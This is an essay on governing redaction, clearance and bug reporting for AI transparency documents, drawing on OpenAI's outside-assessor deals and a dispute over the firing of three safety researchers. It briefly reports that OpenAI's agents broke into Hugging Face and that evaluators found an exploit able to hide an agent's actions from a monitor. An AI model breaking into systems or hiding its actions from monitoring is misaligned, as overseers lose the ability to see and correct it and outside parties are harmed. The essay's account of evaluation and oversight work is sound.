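OpenAI's terms with outside assessors are a useful model for handling disputes. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests of how its models behave, starting in early December 2026. OpenAI can read Transluce's report before publication and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. If they disagree, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, then to the Safety and Security Committee,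 an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee.

The committee receives the complete report whether or not there is a dispute. This is worth copying, because a board that sees only the public version can't know what its executives have cut. If the board sees every redaction and the reason for it, it can also notice patterns, such as a team that calls everything a trade secret.

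The AI safety group Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's assessors, has a good rule for deciding whether a cut is legitimate. thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A company could apply the same rule when its own staff request cuts.

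Authors need a way to appeal, since they usually know best how a cut changes the meaning. An author who objects should get the reason in writing and two working days to propose different wording. If that fails, the appeal goes to somebody who had no part in the decision, such as a member of the board's committee. Authors should also be able to appeal when they think the company plans to publish too much.

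### Reports from outside after publication

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a way for people to contact it. The state must also set up a channel for anyone to report a critical safety incident. Neither is designed for someone who has found a bypass, or an error in a system card, and wants to tell the company.

A company should therefore give an address for such reports in the document, promise a reply within a few days, and state what kinds of testing it permits. Each report should go to both the guardrail owner and the document's author. If someone shows that a filter fails in a way the card rules out, the company needs to correct both the filter and the card, and engineers may fix the filter but forget the card.

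The form should also ask what led the person to the weakness and whether anything the company had published helped. The question is easy to add, and the answers would start to show how often people find bypasses through transparency documents, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Honest researchers will answer more often than attackers, so the results will show how documents help skilled outsiders in general.

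The company and the person reporting then have to agree on when to publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system between July 21 and August 11, 2026, and found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. They announced their findings on October 22, ten weeks after the test ended, after OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards.

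The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a less satisfactory part of that arrangement. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, and they had not verified the fixes. It was reasonable to keep the exploit private until OpenAI had repaired it, but it is harder to see why readers shouldn't know that a redaction exists.

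Documents also go out of date without anyone reporting a problem. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a new or substantially modified model, but contains no express duty to correct an old report when only a guardrail changes. If a company loosens a filter in March, a refusal rate it published in January may no longer be accurate. Before a guardrail change goes live, the engineers making it should have to check the published statements that depend on that guardrail, which they can find in the list the author made for the first review.

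The same check should pick out any redaction that the change has made unnecessary.

### What a small deployer could keep

Most companies that deploy AI have never trained a frontier model, so SB 53's reporting rules don't apply to them. Take an invented travel agency with 12 employees, whose booking assistant runs on another firm's model. It wants to publish two pages on what the assistant does, what it gets wrong and when a person takes over. It doesn't need an executive to settle disputes or a board committee, but it could keep these parts of the workflow:

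- One employee who didn't write the page spends an hour trying to use it to cheat the assistant, for instance to get a refund the agency doesn't owe.
- A lawyer spends an hour on the claims the agency makes to customers and on what its contract with the model's supplier lets it reveal.
- A spreadsheet lists anything the agency cut, why, who agreed and when to look at it again.
- The page gives an email address for problems, and somebody reads the messages every working day.
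- Someone rereads the page whenever the supplier changes the model or its safeguards.

That takes about half a day for each edition. If the agency can do only one of these, it should probably choose the first. A small company's assistant can often do something expensive, such as issue a refund, and an hour spent trying to misuse it may reveal a weakness that matters far more than the wording of the page.

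The last item is easy to forget because the agency hasn't changed anything itself. If the supplier replaces its model, the agency's statement that the assistant "never quotes prices in the wrong currency" may stop being true without anyone at the agency knowing.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company that reviews what its staff publish can also use the review to stop them speaking. OpenAI's dismissal of three employees around the start of October 2026 has made this a current worry among safety researchers, though the public still can't tell exactly why OpenAI dismissed them.

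Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak was METR's main technical contact when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Balesni also worked on OpenAI's own investigation. A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had used disappearing messages on Signal. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

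The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI gave only one reason, the way Korbak communicated with METR, and gave it verbally. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni had sent an outside researcher a proposal on keeping AI reasoning visible, but says OpenAI had authorised the discussion and the shared version contained no company secrets.

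*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Wang, by contrast, was told she was fired over her access to an executive's email. Wang says OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting work and didn't remove it when asked. She later opened a sensitive message by mistake and says she reported it immediately.

OpenAI says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers described in their public letter. It says it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, and has never dismissed anyone for that. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement, which also says that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman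 told the Journal that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

Both accounts have gaps. OpenAI has not said what the further breach was, and its spokeswoman said it had no problem with Wang's email access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong. But the researchers can't rule out evidence they haven't seen, and an employer may have good reasons not to publish details of an investigation, especially if those details include the secrets it was trying to protect. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's history, but that is evidence about OpenAI's reputation more than about what happened.

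The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with outside assessors, but on November 16 it announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their other fear, that colleagues would stop speaking openly, is harder to check because people who are afraid to speak rarely say so in public. Korbak reports hearing from colleagues who are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns.

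### Clearance rules that staff can rely on

The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. Any company could grant that request, whatever the truth about the dismissals. OpenAI already has a written policy on raising concerns, with sections on retaliation and external reporting. But a researcher who talks to METR every day as part of the job isn't necessarily raising a concern, and needs to know which subjects and apps are allowed.

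The law offers only limited help. Under SB 53, frontier developers may not stop staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting a serious danger or a violation of the act, or punish them for doing so. This covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with authority to investigate, but not to outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who sues must show that protected activity contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.

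Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen different defaults for how staff talk to evaluators. Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment.

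OpenAI's rule is clear, but it prevents a worried employee from approaching Apollo in private. Anthropic's seems better for finding problems, because staff need to remember only a few forbidden subjects and can otherwise answer freely. It also carries more risk of a leak, since it relies on everyone recognising those subjects. A company that can't accept this risk could allow private conversations but require the evaluator to confirm anything from them with the company before publishing it. Apollo has agreed to something similar. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point and Apollo can't establish it independently, Apollo can still report the refusal.

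A publication review should cover only what the company publishes in its own name and any descriptions of its guardrails that staff plan to publish. It should not cover reports to regulators, complaints to managers or the board, or opinions about the company's safety that reveal no secrets. The clearance form should list these exceptions, because an employee deciding whether to speak is more likely to read the form than the statute.

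The people who approve documents should not also investigate leaks, or authors will stop showing them difficult drafts. If they refuse to approve a document, they should give a written reason and a date for reconsidering the decision. If the company disciplines someone over a disclosure, it should tell that person in writing which rule they broke and how. It may not be able to explain the decision publicly, but it can show the full file to the board committee that sees the redactions.
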